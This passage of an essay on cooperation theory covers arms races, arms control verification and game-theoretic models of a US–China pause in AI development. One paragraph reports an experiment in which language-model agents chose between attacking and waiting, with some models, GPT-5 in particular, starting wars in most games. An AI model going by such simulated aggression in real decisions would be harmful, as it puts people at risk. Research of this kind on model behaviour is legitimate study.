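The early Cold War is Fearon's main historical case. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to deal with each other for a long time, which should have helped them limit arms. Poor monitoring made this harder, but Fearon thinks the terms on which the race would end were a greater obstacle. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military production indefinitely, and that this gave Washington bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles was prepared to pay for an arms race because he expected Moscow to give way first.

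Governments have behaved similarly in trade negotiations. In the Kennedy Round, they made the key concessions only in May 1967, when the American administration's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass more than once, as each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that the two bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

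He also warns against reading too much into such cases. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over deals they expect to be unenforceable, so fear of cheating will seldom be the main difficulty in the negotiations that scholars can study. The trade rounds are good evidence that bargaining causes delay, but not that it is a bigger obstacle than enforcement across world politics.

Fearon also could not measure governments' discount rates, so he compared agreements by how long the parties expected them to last. Russia and Japan had argued for decades over the Kurile Islands, where both would expect any settlement to be permanent, while central banks often agree quickly on a joint intervention in currency markets. This fits the model, but a currency crisis also makes delay expensive, which would push governments to agree quickly regardless of how they view the future.

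The argument implies that a strong regime may be harder to create than a weak one, because governments bargain harder over rules they expect to last. But regimes also make bargaining easier, since past agreements supply precedents and no government wants to be blamed for wrecking the whole system. When many states negotiate, the others may also go ahead without a state that holds out, as France and Germany threatened to do when talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled.

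### Two experiments on the future

Experimenters can set δ themselves. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) studied bargaining between players whose relative power was about to change. In each round, player A offered player B a share of a resource worth 1. If B refused, both lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent afterwards. B could therefore expect worse offers later, and A could not promise not to exploit its new strength.

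Tingley set the chance of another round at 0.3 for one group of 36 students and at 0.7 for another. The students played the whole set of games twice. In theory, B should accept a good first offer when the chance is 0.3 and refuse every first offer when it is 0.7, much as a declining state might start a war before its rival grows stronger.

| First-round offers refused | Chance of another round 0.3 | Chance of another round 0.7 |
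|---|---|---|
| All offers, both repetitions | 53% | 58% |
| All offers, second repetition | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second repetition | 35% | 61% |

Only the last difference is clearly significant (p < .01). The difference for all offers in the second repetition is borderline (p = .08), and the pooled difference could easily be due to chance (p = .24). The comparison among generous offers is the most informative, because in theory B should accept only an offer of at least about 0.73 when the future is short, and many students offered less. Tingley's results support the direction of the prediction, but behaviour was far from the theoretical extremes, in which B never or always refuses. They don't contradict Axelrod's results, because power never shifts in his game.

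Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the players. In each round the agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, with outcomes ranked as in a Prisoners' Dilemma, and the first attack ended the game. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 320 games, 80 under each of four conditions. When two agents did not know how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in war. The figure was 81.3 per cent with three agents, 100 per cent when two agents knew that there would be exactly ten rounds, and 42.5 per cent when two agents with no known end could exchange public messages.

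The effect of a known end matches the backward reasoning described earlier, and most of those wars began in the first round. But this is weak evidence about states. The first attack ended the game, so no agent could retaliate and the experiment did not test reciprocity. The theory was presumably also in the models' training data. One of Google's agents wrote "I will use backward induction" and worked back from the tenth round to the first. Results also varied greatly by model. Anthropic's models started no wars in the basic game, while OpenAI's GPT-5 went to war in 96.3 per cent of its games across all conditions. Chupilkin presents the method as a way of exploring theories and does not claim that the findings carry over to states.

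### Who decides what a state wants?

Researchers set the payoffs in an experiment, but an analyst of historical cases has to infer them and can easily choose the game that fits the outcome. Fearon complains that cooperation theory gives no guidance on assigning preferences, so most of the explanation depends on the analyst's argument about what the preferences were. For example, Matthew Evangelista, who studied the disarmament talks of the 1950s, concluded that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could get, which makes it Deadlock. Fearon calls the same arms race a war of attrition, and a third analyst could call it a Prisoners' Dilemma with poor monitoring. All three descriptions fit the failure to agree. To choose between them, a historian needs evidence of what leaders wanted, such as Dulles's memorandum, that is independent of the outcome.

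The charge applies to the critics as well. Grieco's k is no easier to observe than δ, and an analyst free to choose the costs of waiting could use Fearon's model to explain almost any long negotiation. According to the 2024 essay, which draws on Powell, realists and institutionalists had built different preferences into the same simple game, so observing behaviour could not settle their dispute.

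Gowa and Helen Milner thought part of the problem was treating a state as a single player. In her 1986 review of Axelrod's book, Gowa criticised its reliance on the "third image", Waltz's name for explanations that start from the international system rather than from individuals or states' internal politics. Milner argued in a 1992 review essay that theories of cooperation neglected domestic politics, which shapes what governments want from an agreement and whether they can get it approved.

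Axelrod and Keohane discussed domestic politics, as in their account of Congress and the Tokyo Round, but they treated it mainly as a second game linked to the international one. They did not explain how ministries, parties and industries produce the preferences that states bring to the international game.

Evangelista reports that in the 1950s President Eisenhower and Dulles thought the arms race costly, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, did not, because of their institutional interests. Evangelista believed that the Chiefs could block concessions. Fearon replied that they had no formal veto, although their testimony could turn Congress against an agreement. The United States was in Deadlock if the Chiefs' view prevailed, but if Eisenhower's did, it was in a costly standoff that it might have ended on the right terms.

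## How well does the theory explain arms control?

Arms control is a hard test of Axelrod and Keohane's theory, because a state that trusts the wrong partner may lose a war. In the symposium's study of arms control, *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson compared three ways of slowing an arms race. A state can act alone, for example by building less, bargain tacitly by answering its rival's restraint with its own, or negotiate. The examples came from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war, so they cannot show which strategies prevent war.

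An arms race requires only that each side prefer both sides building weapons to cutting its own alone (DD > CD). The Prisoners' Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Deadlock all meet this condition. Chicken does not, and Downs and his co-authors rejected it as a model of arms races. According to *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, they found that many races resembled Deadlock, in which offers of reciprocity achieve nothing. Downs later wrote in an encyclopedia entry, *Arms Race*, that no single strategy works on every type of race.

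Even a well-meant unilateral step can have the wrong effect. Suppose a state builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. If the rival keeps its spending fixed, it will own as many weapons as before. If it insists on being able to destroy the same targets, it will build more. Downs and colleagues concluded that one cannot predict which will happen without knowing how badly the rival wants what the weapons can do.

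The most common cause of cooperation in their cases was a third power. Britain and France, for example, were naval rivals in the early 1850s but fought Russia as allies in the Crimean War. The effect could wear off, since historians date the Anglo-French race from 1840 to 1866, a decade past the end of that war. A third power also helps only if the other two fear it more than they fear each other. Zagare uses a three-player Prisoners' Dilemma in *Multilateral Arms Races* to argue that a third power makes restraint much harder if it joins the race as another competitor. He adds that a pause can still be rational for all three if some of them would gain by forming a coalition.

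### Linkage that worked and linkage that failed

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the symposium's best example of successful linkage. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted fixed ratios between their battleship fleets and, as the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* notes, stopped building new battleships for ten years. Axelrod and Keohane attribute the success partly to bargains on other subjects. Japan gave assurances about trade in China and won recognition of its right to territory it had taken from Germany. The negotiators also limited fortifications on some Pacific islands. Each government could therefore accept a naval ratio it disliked in return for something else.

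Naval competition continued after the treaty. The powers turned to ships it did not restrict, and by the late 1920s Britain and the United States were racing to build cruisers.

In 1969, President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tried a different kind of linkage. They wanted progress on arms control to depend on Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. Moscow resisted, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began that November without that help. The threat to withhold talks was weak because the United States wanted them too. At the Washington Naval Conference, by contrast, the governments had exchanged concessions that each side valued differently.

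Linkage later damaged SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979. Many senators already opposed the treaty, and after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. Both governments still said they would respect the limits, and they largely did until 1986. Reciprocity kept much of the bargain in place without ratification, as the theory would predict when each side can see the other's missiles.

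### The disarmament talks of 1955

By May 1955 the Soviet Union and the Western powers were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) classified the talks as Deadlock because declassified American documents showed that the United States did not want the agreement under discussion.

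That verdict is only about American preferences. But one unwilling government is enough to prevent a treaty, and Downs and his co-authors had already used the names of games to describe a single participant's preferences.

Evangelista's evidence is better than most because it includes what officials told one another in private. He quotes minutes of the National Security Council and a memorandum that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Eisenhower in June 1955. The Reagan administration refused to declassify much of that memorandum in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989. His evidence about Moscow is thinner, and includes Nikita Khrushchev's recorded reminiscences and the recollections of a Soviet diplomat who had defected.

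The case also counts against GRIT, an alternative to Tit for Tat in which a state makes a series of conciliatory moves to overcome its opponent's mistrust. Such moves can help if mistrust is the obstacle, but not much if the opponent understands the offer and prefers to keep arming.

### When inspection is dangerous

Axelrod and Keohane list reliable information about other states' conduct among the things that make cooperation easier. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that gathering this information can also make an agreement impossible. They note that arming took about 2.2 per cent of world output in 2016, and that two rivals could in principle save that money by agreeing on whatever outcome an arms race would produce. Rivals seem to forgo such deals because they fear secret cheating. Since a state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors, Coe and Vaynman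 ask why states so often refuse to do so.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles also learns things that would help someone attack it. A treaty must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain by breaking the treaty and using what it had learned. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

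In their model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. In each period the first can secretly spend k on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. The value that the treaty creates for the two states together is S, and G is what the cheat gains by arming successfully, compared with what it would get if the treaty collapsed. Terms that keep the first state honest exist if

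δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because its attempt to arm succeeds and the new weapons become known or because the attempt fails and the monitor detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. As an invented example, let δ = 0.95, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2. The monitor must then detect at least 33 per cent of failed attempts if an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, and at least 87 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent.

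Satellites and spies may meet this requirement. If they don't, the states need inspections. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections affected only the chance of detection, the two states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would get only what it could have had without a treaty, so signing would save money and add no danger. In the model, a deal therefore fails only when deterring cheating requires more openness than the arming state can safely allow.

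In Coe and Vaynman's model, faster detection of cheating makes an agreement easier to keep only if the means of detection do not expose the monitored state to attack. This condition amends the 1985 essay and was absent from the earlier example of detection delay, where faster detection always helped.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases, beginning with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. To prove he had disarmed, he would have had to reveal how he protected himself while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams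 and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters.

American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence cannot establish this, because the US government was trying to remove Saddam and might not have been satisfied with his disarmament alone.

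Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and conscription let armies expand fast, so limits on air forces or armies would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Exposure would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

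Issue linkage and verification therefore both help explain the Washington treaty. Bargains over China and the Pacific made the naval limits worth accepting, and the size of battleships made it possible to check compliance. Linkage would not have been enough if the limits had been impossible to verify.

During the Cold War, talks in 1964 on freezing nuclear forces failed, but similar talks produced SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which could count missiles in fixed silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later found a safer method, in which a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned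 type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off arose in some very expensive rivalries. We cannot infer from this what share of failed negotiations the trade-off caused, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and other obstacles were present in each.

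Their argument also conflicts with Evangelista's. Some scholars blame the failure of arms control on a desire for nuclear superiority. They reply that a state that wants superiority should still prefer a treaty that preserves its lead at less expense. On this reasoning, American officials in 1955 should have sought a better treaty instead of preferring none. But the weaker side has to accept such a treaty, and Dulles thought in 1955 that time would improve the American position. A government that expects its position to improve may refuse every treaty its rival would sign, even if inspections pose no danger.

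### Doubt about the other government

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman asks when states will accept the drawbacks of monitoring. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so agreements between willing equals are even less common.

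She argues that political upheaval in one country can lead its adversary to sign an arms control agreement. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes foreign governments less sure whether the country will cooperate or cheat. Governments that had expected cooperation and relied on informal restraint hedge by writing an agreement with light monitoring. Those that had expected cheating and refused to deal may now risk an agreement, provided that it includes intrusive inspections.

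A simple example, which is not Vaynman's, shows how the second path works. Suppose that a treaty is worth 4 to a state if its adversary complies and −6 if the adversary cheats. Inspections reduce the state's payoff by 1, but they catch cheating early enough to limit its total loss to 2.

| Chance that the adversary will comply | Value without inspections | Value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.0 | −1.5 |
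| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 2.5 |

At 10 per cent the state refuses any treaty. At 50 per cent it will sign only if the treaty includes inspections, and at 90 per cent it does not want to pay for them.

In the example, however, a state that moves from 10 to 50 per cent becomes more optimistic about its adversary as well as less certain, and the optimism alone could explain why it signs. Vaynman's first path is better evidence for her claim, because governments on that path sign after becoming more worried.

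Her example is the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the midterm elections. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman's earlier article attributed the treaty to safer inspections and to a new Soviet judgement that inspections would embarrass the military more than weaken it. Changes of leadership may have led both governments to reconsider inspections, but a single treaty cannot show how much each factor mattered.

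New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Weisiger (2024) had argued in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the great powers were not seriously open to a deal, whatever the technical problems of inspection. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened Cold War leaders into negotiating, and nothing comparable had happened since. Each year without nuclear use also made the danger seem more remote.

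Weisiger argues that linking arms control to the war in Ukraine made agreement even harder. American officials did not want to secure arms control through concessions that would help Russia win the war, while some Russians wanted to hold arms control back as a bargaining chip for talks about the war. If either government seemed eager for a treaty, the other would be encouraged to demand more. Linking issues, which helped produce the Washington treaty, can therefore also delay negotiations.

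### A pause in AI development

Some recent work applies the theory to artificial intelligence. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, cites Axelrod and Keohane for the claim that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and their shared stake is large. Gan argues that a pause in advanced AI development by two leading powers would meet both conditions. Under one such proposal, Plan A of the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

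Gan models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gets less of this help as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

In a joint pause, both countries stop research that makes AI more capable but continue research on safety. Their computing power still doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up sooner. It would catch up in 12 months if it cheated from the first day, in 8.6 months if it started after a year, and in 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader has only that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

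Each country faces a Prisoners' Dilemma. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 1. If one country advances secretly and the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the second country discovers the cheating in time, it also resumes advancing, and both get 1. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, where q is the probability of timely discovery, so the pause holds if q is at least about 0.32.

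Discoveries arrive at random, on average m times a month. The chance of at least one discovery within a response time of w months is q = 1 − e^(−mw). For q to reach 0.32, m must be 0.383/w, so a shorter response time requires more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the amount by which a pause is better than a race. Both conditions can be met only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that the loss from adequate monitoring would exceed the gain from a pause.

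| Assumptions | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which a pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | never |

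In Gan's model, matched safety research helps by lowering the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. The model's limit is month 31.8, because after that the assumed 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. They also depend on how dangerous a race would be. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a pause can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not credible.

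Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's calibration, however, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first once the pause ends. The results also depend on the follower being well behind in computing power. With equal computing power, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the main example's monitoring cost.

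Gan's monitoring costs include only resources, not the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors might learn something useful to a rival. Including that danger would make the dates earlier. The model also covers only one decision about whether to cheat. Gan, again citing Axelrod and Keohane, says that repeated renewals could make an agreement easier by lengthening the shadow of the future.

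*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were because civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, verification is harder, entry is cheaper, and there are both economic and military reasons to move quickly. Dasdan points to the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. But those states were already fighting each other, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how rivals at peace would act if both feared the same catastrophe.

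Dasdan also argues that repetition cannot sustain cooperation on AI, partly because players would have to observe one another's actions perfectly. But cooperation does not require perfect observation. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, although a government might not find this very reassuring, since an attempt to cheat would still have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding.

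Dasdan and Gan also disagree about the number of players. Dasdan describes many independent developers, while Gan's game has two governments, each able to halt AI development in its own country. If a third state or a company outside their control could catch up during the pause, it would not be enough for the two governments to monitor each other.
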